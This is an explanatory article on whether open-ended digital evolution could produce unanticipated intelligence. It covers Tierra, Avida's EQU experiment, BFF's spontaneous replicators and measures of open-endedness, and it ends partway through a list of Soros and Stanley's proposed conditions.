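# Can open-ended digital evolution produce intelligence that humans cannot anticipate?

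## What digital evolution is and what the question asks

Digital evolution is the copying, variation and selection of programs or other data structures inside a computer. Engineers use it to search for designs, such as a stable gait for a legged robot, and other researchers use it to study evolution more easily than they could in living populations. Some researchers think that digital evolution without a fixed goal could produce minds that its makers did not foresee and do not understand. That claim combines several separate ones, and much of it depends on what "open-ended" and "anticipate" mean.

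Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, define digital evolution as evolution in which both the genetic material and the procedure that evolves it are digital. Their definition includes programs that evolve in a computer and then control a physical robot, but excludes "wet" artificial life, which looks for other physical materials that might support life. They regard these digital systems as real instances of evolution, not simulations of it. Unlike a weather model, which contains no rain, a population of programs does undergo copying, copying errors and unequal survival.

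### The three conditions for evolution

Evolution needs replication (things make copies of themselves, or something else copies them), variation (the copies differ) and differential fitness (some variants leave more copies than others). The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Lehman and colleagues quote, holds that evolution will occur wherever these conditions are met, whatever the material. Biologists usually state heredity explicitly too. Offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals, or any advantage would be lost in the next generation.

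A population of four eight-bit strings can illustrate the conditions. Each string is a list of instructions for a walker on a line, where 1 means a step forward and 0 a step back. The string is the *genotype*, the inherited code. The walker's final position is the *phenotype*, the body or behaviour that the code produces. The experimenter also writes a *fitness function*, a score that determines which candidates reproduce. Here, the score is the final position. In every generation, the computer discards the two lowest-scoring strings and copies each of the other two twice, once exactly and once with a *mutation*, which flips a single randomly chosen bit.

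| Start | Generation 1 | Generation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 11010110 (+2) | 11110110 (+4) | 11110111 (+6) |
| 01101001 (0) | 11010110 (+2) | 11110110 (+4) |
| 00100101 (−2) | 01101001 (0) | 11010110 (+2) |
| 01001000 (−4) | 00101001 (−2) | 11000110 (0) |
| Average −1 | Average +1 | Average +3 |

Two of the four mutations were harmful. One of these produced the string 00101001, which ended two places behind its parent and was removed in the next round of selection. The other two mutations helped, and the second built on the first to produce 11110111, a string nobody had written.

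If any condition is missing, the improvement stops. Without mutation, generation 2 would consist of four copies of 11010110, and the score would stay at +2. If the computer filled each generation with random strings, so that nothing passed from parent to offspring, the average would stay near 0. If it chose parents at random, the strings would still change, but in no particular direction.

The genotypes in real systems are far longer, and the path from code to behaviour is less direct. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* describes how programs in Avida, a widely used platform, copy their own code instruction by instruction and mutate when a random instruction replaces the correct one. Mutation need not be random. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) deliberately leaves randomness out of the conditions because selection can also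 work on variation that is already biased in a useful direction. So the *mutation operator*, which turns a parent into a changed offspring, can be a random procedure or a much better informed one, such as a language model.

### Selection by a score and selection by survival

The walkers evolve under a score written by people. Lehman and colleagues compare this to horse breeding, where the breeder decides which animals mate, so selection reflects a human goal. Most engineering applications of digital evolution work this way.

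The alternative is to write no score. Programs then compete for scarce resources such as memory or processor time, and those that copy themselves before they disappear make up the next population. Tierra, an early system of self-copying programs, and Avida both rely on this kind of competition.

An example from Godfrey-Smith's paper shows how selection can happen without anyone scoring the individuals. Individuals of types A and B both reproduce by splitting into two offspring of their own type, but A splits every day and B every second day. Starting from one of each, there are 16 As and 4 Bs after four days, so A's share has risen from half to 80 per cent. Every individual has exactly two offspring, so A's share grows only because A reproduces faster. Godfrey-Smith uses the example to argue against textbook summaries that define fitness as number of offspring, since A and B would be equally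 fit under that definition.

Godfrey-Smith also remarks that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. The distinction does affect what people can foresee. An experimenter who writes a fitness function defines success in advance, even if the function leaves open how an organism will achieve it. When survival is the only criterion, the experimenter still designs the world and its instruction set, but what counts as success depends on what the other organisms are doing.

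### Artificial life

The hope of evolving complex machines is about as old as the electronic computer. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann was looking for ways to design immensely complex machines. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history of self-reproducing machines, he saw self-reproduction and evolution as a way to produce automata that could solve real problems.

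Von Neumann's design has a building unit, a copying unit, a control unit and a tape that describes the whole machine. The building unit follows the tape to construct a second machine. The copying unit then duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the new machine receives the copy. A change to the tape therefore passes to the offspring, and von Neumann showed that such changes could let offspring perform more complex tasks than their parents. He completed a detailed design for only one version, a grid in which one machine and its tape take up about 200,000 cells, and no computer of the time could run it.

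Nils Aall Barricelli, a visitor to von Neumann's group at Princeton, ran the first evolution experiments on a computer in 1953. His organisms were whole numbers on a strip of squares. In an earlier version, which he worked out by hand on graph paper, each number copied itself to another square, and collisions between copies produced mutations. Replication, variation and selection made the system adapt, but it could then reach a stable state without evolving anything interesting. Barricelli was dissatisfied that the numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers". He changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number nearby. Clusters of cooperating numbers appeared, and they reproduced, mutated, repaired themselves and acquired parasites.

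The field that took up this work is *artificial life*, which studies life-like processes by building them, mostly in software. The computer scientist Christopher Langton named it and organised its first workshop, at Los Alamos in 1987. In *A New Definition of Artificial Life*, Langton argues that biologists struggle to tell the essential properties of life from accidents of Earth's history because they can examine life on only one planet, and that artificial examples would help. He also makes the stronger claim that people will eventually create life itself in machines, not just models of it. Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, reports that nobody has yet exhibited a virtual system with all the properties her definition of life requires (self-maintenance, agency and open-ended adaptation), though some systems are arguably alive in part.

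A process is *open-ended* if it keeps producing new things without settling down. *Open-Ended Evolution* (Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, 2016) reports on a workshop where researchers agreed on little more than that, and notes that some definitions also require the organisms or their ecosystem to grow more complex. By the time of *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024), researchers largely agreed on what open-ended evolution looks like from the outside, but less on what a system needs in order to produce it. The walkers are not open-ended under anyone's definition, because only 256 strings of eight bits exist and the score can go no higher once 11111111 has appeared.

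### Four questions in one

Whether open-ended digital evolution can produce intelligence that humans cannot anticipate depends on four questions. Does the process keep producing new things? Does it reach intelligence? Could people have predicted the result? Can they understand it afterwards?

An evolving system can keep producing new things without producing anything unpredictable or intelligent. Taylor and colleagues mention a trivial system in which bit strings can grow and the environment favours longer ones. It produces new strings until memory runs out, but anyone can predict what they will be like, and none of them is intelligent.

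It is just as easy to write a program that is unpredictable but not intelligent. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried.

Predicting a system's behaviour is also different from understanding it. Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, yet able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Conversely, Lehman and colleagues warn that many evolved results that astonished the experimenters are easy to explain once seen, and that the surprise then looks foolish in hindsight.

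Intelligence here means an individual organism's ability to learn, remember, plan and solve problems unlike those its ancestors faced. Consciousness is a separate matter. The definition is limited to individuals because evolution itself finds solutions, and it is easy to credit an organism with what evolution did. The string 11110111, for example, walks well, but it has learned nothing and would take the same eight steps whatever its surroundings.

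Stepney draws on Dennett's image of a tower, which makes the same distinction. The ground floor is Darwinian evolution, where adaptation happens across generations. On the next floor, an organism learns from reward and punishment in its own lifetime. Higher floors add mental models of the world, learning from others and the use of tools. Everything above the ground floor needs some form of memory, an internal state that experience can change so that the same stimulus later produces a different response. Whether digital evolution reaches intelligence depends on how far up this tower its organisms get.

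### What "cannot anticipate" can mean

An old objection holds that a machine can produce only what its makers have, in effect, put there. Ada Lovelace raised it in the 1840s in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote, in a passage Turing quotes, that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do only what people know how to order it to perform. Lovelace denied that the machine could be the author of its results, but she accepted that it could give people answers they did not already have. Her notes say that it could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, provided that somebody knew the series of operations.

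Turing considered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take people by surprise, and replied, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He admitted that this was largely because he calculated too little, or in a hurry. But he thought the objection rested on the fallacy that a mind which takes in a fact immediately takes in all its consequences. He expected critics to reply that the surprise is due to a creative act by the observer and does the machine no credit. He answered that surprise requires the same creative act when it comes from a person or a book.

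This seems right as a reply about surprise, but someone on Lovelace's side could concede that the result is surprising and still argue that the experimenter is its author. They might say that the experimenter did not write 11110111 but did order a string that walks forward, and got one. This defence is fairly good where a fitness function selects the organisms. It is much weaker where survival does, because the experimenter has then given the organism no order to carry out.

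Turing himself planned to develop a learning machine much as a breeder would. He proposed building a simple "child machine", teaching it, and trying variants. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a mutation to fix it.

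Surprise is the weakest meaning of "cannot anticipate." Lehman and colleagues define it as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, and they stress that it is subjective. A more careful or better-informed person might have predicted the same result.

A stronger meaning is that nobody, however careful, could know the result without running the program, even with a complete description of its rules. Lehman and colleagues point to a well-known finding of theoretical computer science that this is true of many programs. Some aspects of the outcome may still be predictable. For example, nobody knows in advance which bit of the string 11010110 a mutation will flip, but three of its eight bits are 0s, so the chance of an improvement is exactly three in eight.

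Turing similarly says that a digital computer could not predict the exact answer of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities, but could imitate one convincingly. Asked for the value of pi, it could pick 3.14 with probability 0.55 and nearby values with smaller probabilities.

In the strongest sense, "cannot anticipate" means that people cannot estimate even the odds of different kinds of result. An insurer can set a premium without knowing which house will burn down, but only because it knows roughly how often houses burn. Estimating odds requires a list of the possible kinds of outcome, and an open-ended process may add to that list. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of language-model agents that share an artificial world, raises this difficulty for researchers trying to measure such systems. Most definitions of open-endedness make them choose beforehand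 what to look at, but the systems produce novelty along dimensions that nobody can fully anticipate.

At the workshop that Taylor and colleagues describe, Wolfgang Banzhaf distinguished novelty within a model of a system from novelty that forces a change in the model. A walker that ends at +8 for the first time is new only within the model, and anyone could have worked out the odds of it at the start. No walker can force a change in the model, because none can leave the line.

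## How self-copying programs evolve

The computer copied the walkers on a line, using a procedure that mutations could not change. In Tierra, Avida and BFF, a program that reproduces carries the code for its own copying, so a mutation can change how it reproduces as well as what else it does. A program that causes copies of itself to be made is called a *replicator*. The designers of Tierra and Avida wrote the first replicator by hand, while BFF's designers started from random bytes.

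### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra in 1990. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes it as a virtual computer, simulated in software, whose programs share one memory of about 60,000 instructions. Ray avoided the machine code of real computers partly for safety, since evolving programs might turn into viruses that keep changing. He also thought such code too brittle, because almost any random change to a working program breaks it.

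His own language tolerates mutation better because it has only 32 instructions and no numerical addresses. To jump to another piece of code, a program gives a short pattern of 0s and 1s, and the system searches nearby memory for the same pattern with every 0 and 1 swapped. A jump followed by 0001 leads to the nearest 1110. Ray borrowed this "address by template" from proteins, which bind by matching shapes and need no coordinates.

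A run starts with a single program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, which does nothing except reproduce. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning (1111) and end (1110), subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves a block of memory of that size. It then calls its copying routine, which begins at the pattern 1100 and copies the program into the new block one instruction at a time. When the copy is complete, the ancestor executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the offspring its own processor. The ancestor then starts again.

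Tierra gives each processor a short turn and then repeats the round. Copying flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and bits elsewhere in memory flip at a lower rate. Once programs fill 80 per cent of the memory, a routine named the reaper deletes them from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and a program moves up when its instructions fail, so old and error-prone programs tend to be deleted first, though no part of the system scores programs for what they do.

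A program can write only to its own block and the block it has reserved for its offspring, but it can read and run code anywhere in memory.

### Parasites, immunity and cheats

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Ray traced how a single flipped bit can produce one. The flip changes the marker of the copying routine from 1100 to 1110, which is also the marker for the end of the program. The mutant therefore measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copies only the first 45.

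The 45-instruction offspring, a parasite, lacks the copying routine but still has the instruction that calls it. When the parasite makes the call, Tierra searches for the pattern 1100, finds it in a neighbouring program and moves the parasite's processor there. The processor already holds the parasite's address and length, so the neighbour's routine copies the parasite. Control then returns to the parasite, which divides normally.

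The parasite does not harm the host directly, but the host now competes with a program little more than half its size. Parasites cannot take over completely, because when hosts become scarce, most parasites are too far from any copying routine, their calls fail, and the errors move them up the reaper's queue. Ray found that the two populations rose and fell in cycles, as predators and prey do. In a test with mutation switched off, he started with hosts of 20 different sizes, and only 8 sizes survived. When he repeated the test with a parasite added, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite's.

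Programs of 79 instructions later dominated some runs, and at least some of them resisted parasites. Ray tested this resistance by placing a 45-instruction parasite between two of these programs. The parasite reproduced a little and then died out, whereas it coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor. A 51-instruction descendant of the parasite eventually overcame the resistance. It differed from its parent by seven inserted instructions, whose origin Ray could not determine.

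Other hosts evolved into *hyper-parasites*, which exploit parasites. When a parasite's processor enters a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine sends it through the code that the hyper-parasite uses to measure itself, instead of returning it to the parasite. This code replaces the parasite's address and length with the hyper-parasite's, so the processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. A hyper-parasite can therefore produce two offspring at once, one with its own processor and one with the captured processor (Ray, 1996).

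Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives. Among these, a 61-instruction "social" program evolved that could reproduce only beside others of its kind. To return to its beginning, it jumped to a pattern that each social program carried at its end. The jump landed in the tail of the preceding program in memory, and execution continued from there into its own beginning. This saved space, but a cheat of only 27 instructions could sit between two social programs and capture the processor as it passed from one to the other. The sequence from ancestor to cheats took about a billion executed instructions.

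*Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes another run, which Ray let continue for 15 billion instructions. A program from the end of that run copied three instructions instead of one on each pass through its copying loop. Each pass also tests whether the copying is finished and jumps back to the start, so the program did these steps once for every three instructions it copied. Programmers call this "unrolling the loop".

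Ray wrote the ancestor, the language, the template search, the reaper and the rule that programs may run each other's code. He did not write a parasite or a defence against one, and he designed the ancestor only to copy itself. But his rules made parasitism possible, and the step from ancestor to parasite is short enough for a reader of the ancestor's code to follow by hand. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg report that parasites also emerge readily in other models and in laboratory experiments, and that they appear to be inevitable in evolving populations of replicators. Someone who knew this could have predicted parasites in Tierra, though probably not the 27-instruction cheat.

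### Avida

Avida, which dates from 1993, places self-copying programs, or organisms, in the cells of a grid. Each has a private memory and its own processor, so it cannot live by running a neighbour's code. According to *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015), an organism must allocate memory, copy itself into that memory, and split off the copy to reproduce. The offspring then takes over the parent's cell or a neighbouring one, killing any organism already there.

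The other difference from Tierra is that organisms can earn extra processor time by computing logic functions. The environment supplies 32-bit strings, and an organism that outputs the correct result of one of nine functions runs faster and reproduces sooner. Avida therefore combines competition among self-copying programs with tasks and rewards that its designers chose.

Darwin argued that complex organs such as the eye must have evolved through many intermediate stages, but most of those intermediates are extinct. Avida records every ancestor, so Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it to test his claim in their 2003 paper, *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. They studied the hardest of the nine functions, EQU (short for "equals"), which outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ.

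Only one of Avida's 26 instructions, *nand*, performs logic. It compares two bit strings and outputs 0 where both have a 1, and 1 everywhere else. An organism must build every other logic function out of nand operations, and the reward for a function doubles with each additional operation it needs.

| Function | Outputs 1 where | Fewest nand operations | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
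| NOT | the input is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | the inputs are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both inputs are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR-NOT | the first is 1 or the second is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND-NOT | the first is 1 and the second is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both inputs are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | the inputs differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | the inputs agree | 5 | 32 |

EQU takes five nand operations. For the four-bit strings A = 1100 and B = 1010, A nand B gives 0111. The nand of that result with A gives 1011, and with B it gives 1101. The nand of these two is 0110, which is XOR, with a 1 wherever A and B differ. The nand of 0110 with itself reverses every bit and gives 1001, which is EQU. An organism must also fetch the inputs, hold the intermediate results in the right places and output the answer. The shortest EQU program that Lenski and colleagues could write had 19 instructions,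 and it could not reproduce.

### The EQU experiment

Each of 50 populations started with 3,600 identical copies of a hand-written ancestor, and the populations differed only in their random numbers. Of the ancestor's 50 instructions, 15 copied it and the other 35 were blanks that did nothing. It could perform none of the nine functions, and no single mutation could give it even the simplest. Copying introduced an average of 0.225 mutations per offspring, and each run lasted for almost 16,000 generations at the ancestor's speed.

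EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. In each of these, Lenski and colleagues took the first organism that could perform EQU and replaced its instructions one at a time with a blank to see which ones EQU depended on. The number ranged from 17 to 43, with a median of 28. The organism with 17 did not necessarily use fewer instructions than the human solution, because it had some redundant code, and replacing one instruction at a time does not reveal those that have a backup.

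In the one population the team followed in detail, the line of descent from the ancestor to the first organism to perform EQU had 111 steps at which offspring differed from parent. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. The last step was a single mutation, but EQU in this organism depended on 35 instructions. Of those, 22 also served simpler functions, so most of what EQU needed was already in place and in use.

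Most of the 18 harmful mutations reduced fitness by about 3 per cent or less, but two cut it by more than half. One of these came immediately before EQU and destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND. To test whether EQU depended on this mutation or had only compensated for its harm, the team reversed it in the first EQU organism, and EQU disappeared. The harmful mutation was therefore a *stepping stone*, an intermediate result that leads to a later one without looking like progress towards it. The step before EQU was harmful in five of the 23 populations, and in three of these EQU depended on it.

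Two further experiments changed the rewards. In the first, the team withdrew the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions and ran ten populations in each of the 36 possible environments. EQU evolved in 124 of the 360 populations (34 per cent), compared with 46 per cent originally, but the difference was not statistically significant. EQU evolved at least once in every environment, so it did not require any particular simpler function or pair of them.

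The second experiment rewarded only EQU. None of 50 populations evolved it, even though they tried more genotypes than the original populations, an average of about 21 million each compared with 12 million. A genome of 50 instructions has about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible forms, so random trial alone had little chance of finding EQU. Rewarding simpler functions had allowed EQU to evolve in the original experiment by giving selection intermediate steps to preserve.

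Lenski and colleagues expected critics to say that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding the functions from which EQU can be built. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates, and that the second experiment confirmed this. The reply works as a defence of Darwin's theory, but the objection has some force on the question of what people can anticipate. The experimenters chose to reward EQU and set a graded series of rewards below it, so they were aiming for this result. However, they did not write any of the 23 solutions or choose the routes, which took between 51 and 721 mutational steps.

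### Accidental genome doubling

Genomes in Avida can also grow in a way that nobody planned. *Evolution of genetic organization in digital organisms* describes an organism that unrolled its copying loop, as Ray's program had done, so that each pass copied two instructions. Lehman and colleagues report that when a second copy instruction enters the loop of an organism whose genome has an odd length, the organism can produce offspring twice as long as itself.

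A genome with an odd number of instructions doubles in length because the loop checks whether it has reached the end only after copying each pair. If the genome has 51 instructions, the loop has copied 50 after 25 passes and 52 after 26, so it never checks at 51. Genomes in Avida are circular, so copying continues from the beginning. A check first coincides with the end of the genome after 51 passes, when the offspring has 102 instructions.

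Doubling gives the offspring a second copy of every instruction. Mutations can then change one copy while the other keeps performing the original function. Biologists consider duplicated genes important for a similar reason, but here the duplication began as a side effect of faster copying.

### Can replication start by chance?

Tierra and Avida show what happens once a replicator exists. Researchers long wrote the first one by hand because they assumed that chance would never produce it. *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with a typical hand-written Avida ancestor of 15 instructions. If it were the only replicator of its length, a thousand processors each testing a million programs per second would need about 50,000 years to find it.

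The team found shorter replicators by testing all 209 billion possible programs of eight instructions. Of these, 914 could reproduce. No program of seven instructions could. The team then let each of the 914 evolve. The replicators fell into two groups with different copying code, and only one group evolved logic functions. If a world's first replicator arose by chance, it might therefore have limited what could evolve there.

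In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues asked whether replicators would arise without an exhaustive search by the experimenters, if random programs simply ran and overwrote one another. Their main system, BFF, adapts a deliberately minimal programming language named Brainfuck. BFF has ten instructions and two "heads", markers that point to positions in memory. Four instructions move the heads left or right, two add one to or subtract one from the byte at the first head, two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and two mark the start and end of a loop.

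The "soup" contains 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, so a random program contains two or three instructions on average and mostly does nothing. In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs programs at random. It joins each pair into one 128-byte string, runs the string for a limited number of steps, cuts it in half and returns both halves to the soup. Code and data share the same space, so a program can rewrite itself and its partner. The computer doesn't score programs, and it doesn't add any to the soup or remove any from it.

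A replicator in this world is a program that overwrites its partner with a copy of itself. One that evolved was built around the five-character loop `[{.>]`. Each pass moves the second head back one place, copies the byte at the first head to that position, and moves the first head forward. The loop repeats until it reaches a zero. This writes the program backwards into its partner, but the program was a palindrome, so the reversed copy worked just as well.

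### Forty per cent of runs and the controls

The team detected replicators by compressing the whole soup, because thousands of copies of one program compress very well and random bytes hardly compress. Replicators took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then tested whether the replicators came from the random starting bytes or from random mutation. To check the starting bytes, they stopped 1,000 runs after 128 epochs, before much else could happen, and found that a replicator had taken over in only three. When they planted a working replicator in the soup, it took over within the same time in 22 per cent of runs, so the test could detect replicators present at the start. When they switched mutation off, takeovers were about as frequent as before, and when they also fixed the sequence of pairings, takeovers occurred in about half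 the runs. They concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other.

Whether replicators arose depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth that allows a one-byte replicator, replicators took over nearly every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest replicator the team could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose in billions of executions. None arose in a variant where 25 bytes were enough, either. The team suspects that the length of the shortest replicator largely determines whether one will arise, but expects other factors to matter too.

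The designers of BFF supplied a copy instruction, an interpreter to carry out the instructions, and a world that always places one program next to another, but they wrote no ancestor or fitness function. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this fixed interpreter with Barricelli's "norms", the rules that defined how his numbers interacted. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) similarly contrasts it with von Neumann's machine, which carries its own construction unit. A BFF program only has to copy bytes, because the system turns those bytes into a working program.

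### What later experiments changed

Part of the same Google team has since revised the explanation. The 2024 experiments could detect a replicator only after it had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested for replicators directly by running a program against random partners several times in succession and checking whether its bytes survived. They could then distinguish a replicator's first appearance from its spread. They compared BFF with methods that generate programs at random and never let them interact.

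| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Pairs of programs running in BFF | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions BFF writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

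Interaction is about six times as effective as random sampling at finding replicators, but a simple change to the mix of bytes is much more effective. The byte value 64 helps because it can set the two heads exactly one program length apart. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction is not an especially powerful way to find replicators, although a replicator cannot spread without it. When they blocked programs from building longer strings out of pieces they had already copied, replicators still appeared but no longer took over.

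This weakens the idea that the soup assembles its first replicator step by step, as organisms build on earlier organisms. The 2024 observation that replicators arise in an unseeded soup still holds. The fastest random methods also rely on human knowledge of what a BFF replicator needs, so they don't show what an uninformed search would achieve.

The 2024 soups produced programs that could copy themselves and did little else. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added arithmetic tasks. They filled a grid with 524,288 random 32-byte programs written in the code of the Z80, a real microprocessor. They divided the grid into 32 regions and gave the programs in each region a polynomial to calculate, such as a quadratic. A program that gave correct answers for three test inputs had a 100 per cent chance of interacting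 with a partner, minus a penalty for running slowly, while one that failed had a 30 per cent chance. Correct answers improved only a program's chance of interacting, and it still had to copy itself.

Copying and calculation both evolved from the random start. The first successful replicators copied themselves two bytes at a time, using a long chain of instructions that filled the entire program. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell, because they had no room for calculation and overwrote programs that could calculate. They were then replaced by replicators built on LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. These needed only a few bytes for copying, which left room for calculation, and the number of solved tasks rose again. Compact replicators also took over in runs without tasks, because they survive mutation better, but tasks sped up the takeover.

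The processor's built-in LDIR instruction copies blocks of memory, so the programs did not have to evolve a way to do this. When Cicala and colleagues removed LDIR and two related instructions, the programs evolved a loop around a simpler instruction that copies one byte. This took much longer, and in runs without tasks the loop had not fully taken over after ten million epochs.

As with EQU, solving easier tasks first helped programs solve the harder polynomials. Populations 32 times as large as one region, each given a single task, solved at most the 15 simplest of the 32 tasks. Partial credit for nearly correct answers did not help. The regions did far better when about one interaction in twenty paired a program with a partner from anywhere on the grid, because programs that had solved an easy polynomial could then move to a region with a harder one. The designers did not specify the order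 in which tasks should build on each other, but they did choose the 32 tasks and the rate of exchange.

Cicala and colleagues also tested whether it helps for programs to evolve their own copying, by replacing self-copying with a built-in procedure that duplicated each program exactly. These programs had all 32 bytes free for calculation, and their populations solved more of the hard tasks than the self-copying populations had. The self-copying populations reached their solutions by a wider variety of routes, even when the team raised the mutation rate in the populations with built-in copying.

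## How open-endedness is measured and why runs stall

Long runs of Tierra produced parasites, defences against parasites, and cheats. Deciding whether such a run is still producing anything new requires a definition of "new" and a way to count it. In *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) found that different authors equate open-endedness with perpetual novelty, evolution that has no upper limit, continual growth in complexity, or life itself. Banzhaf and colleagues regard endless novelty as necessary but not sufficient for open-endedness, and endless growth in complexity as sufficient but not necessary.

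### Evolutionary activity statistics

The best-known test comes from Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*. It rests on the idea that useful innovations persist, so that persistence can serve as a sign of usefulness. The researcher chooses a kind of *component*, such as a genotype or a biological family, and gives each component a counter aᵢ(t), which goes up by one for every time step in which component i exists. Four quantities follow:

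- Diversity, D(t), is the number of components present at time t.
- Total activity, A(t) = Σ aᵢ(t), is the sum of their counters.
- Mean activity is A(t) / D(t).
- New activity, N(t) = (1 / D(t)) × Σ aᵢ(t), includes in its sum only components whose counters have just become high enough to suggest that the component is useful.

Suppose three genotypes have existed for 6, 2 and 1 steps. Diversity is 3, total activity is 9 and mean activity is 3. If the second genotype dies out in the next step and the others survive, diversity falls to 2, total activity is 7 + 2 = 9, and mean activity rises to 4.5, although nothing new has appeared.

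Bedau and colleagues run a *neutral shadow* beside the real population to separate usefulness from survival. Both have the same mutation rate and the same timing of births and deaths, but in the shadow the computer chooses at random which individual reproduces or dies. A genotype can last a long time in the shadow only by luck. The researchers subtract the shadow's activity from the real population's and sort what remains into three classes.

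| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | neutral shadows; Echo with extreme mutation rates |
| 2. Bounded | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
| 3. Unbounded | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record |

Echo is John Holland's model of agents that fight, trade and mate. At its best settings, useful new genotypes kept appearing, but diversity levelled off. In the fossil record, diversity kept rising. Bedau and colleagues studied that record through two data sets, one of 7,111 families and one of 3,358 families of marine animals.

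The comparison is not quite even because nobody can run a shadow of the Earth. The team instead assumed that any family common enough to leave fossils was well adapted. They also acknowledge that researchers have more fossils from recent periods than from older ones, which exaggerates the rise. Their definition of "unbounded" is demanding because the highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, must not approach zero in the long run. Diversity that grew forever as the square root of time would therefore count as bounded.

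Tierra did not reach the unbounded class either, according to *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*. A few systems have since reached it, notably Geb, an artificial-life program that Alastair Channon tested. But Banzhaf and colleagues note that the systems that pass are far less diverse and complex than nature, which raises doubts about the test.

*The MODES Toolbox*, by Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, describes one way a run can pass the test without evolving anything interesting. If selection preserves a genotype unchanged, its counter keeps rising while the shadow run soon loses that genotype, so mean activity grows indefinitely. Channon proposed using the median instead, which a single old genotype cannot distort, but the median also grows if selection preserves more than half of the components. In *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, Borg and colleagues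 (2022) still consider the test the best available, but note that it does not distinguish new traits that build on earlier ones from those that do not.

A recent test shows how much the shadow matters. *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026) studied ToLSim, a grid world whose agents clone themselves and eat one another. The researchers treated each value of an inherited property, such as a speed of 3, as a component, and ran the world 20 times for two million steps. Total activity seemed to grow without limit in eight runs, levelled off in four and was unclear in eight. After they subtracted the shadow, all 20 runs failed, and new activity was zero most of the time. They judged the curves by eye, but a stricter method would probably have changed little because the result was so uniform.

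### Change, novelty, complexity and ecology

Dolson and colleagues think that open-endedness is a matter of degree, and that sorting systems into open-ended and not open-ended has been unproductive. Their MODES toolbox takes four measurements instead. It first discards genomes that have no descendants a set number of generations later. It then reduces each remaining genome to its informative sites, the positions where replacing the instruction with a blank would change the organism's fitness. If P(k) is the set of genomes left at checkpoint k, the measures are:

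- Change: the number of genomes in P(k) that were not in P(k − 1).
- Novelty: the number of genomes in P(k) that were not in any earlier set.
- Complexity: the largest number of informative sites in any genome in P(k).
- Ecology: the Shannon entropy −Σ p log p, where p is each genome's share of the population. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 for a single genome and 2 for four equally common ones.

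A population that alternates forever between two genomes scores 1 for change at every checkpoint, but 0 for novelty once both genomes have appeared. In *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024), these three properties were also only loosely linked, so a rise in one is weak evidence of a rise in another.

### Four proposed conditions

Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley took a different approach in 2014 and asked what a world needs in order to be open-ended. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, summarise the four conditions that they proposed as necessary:

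- Individuals must meet some minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
- The evolution of new individuals must create new ways to meet that criterion.
- Individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with the world.
- The encoding must not limit how complex the phenotype can become.

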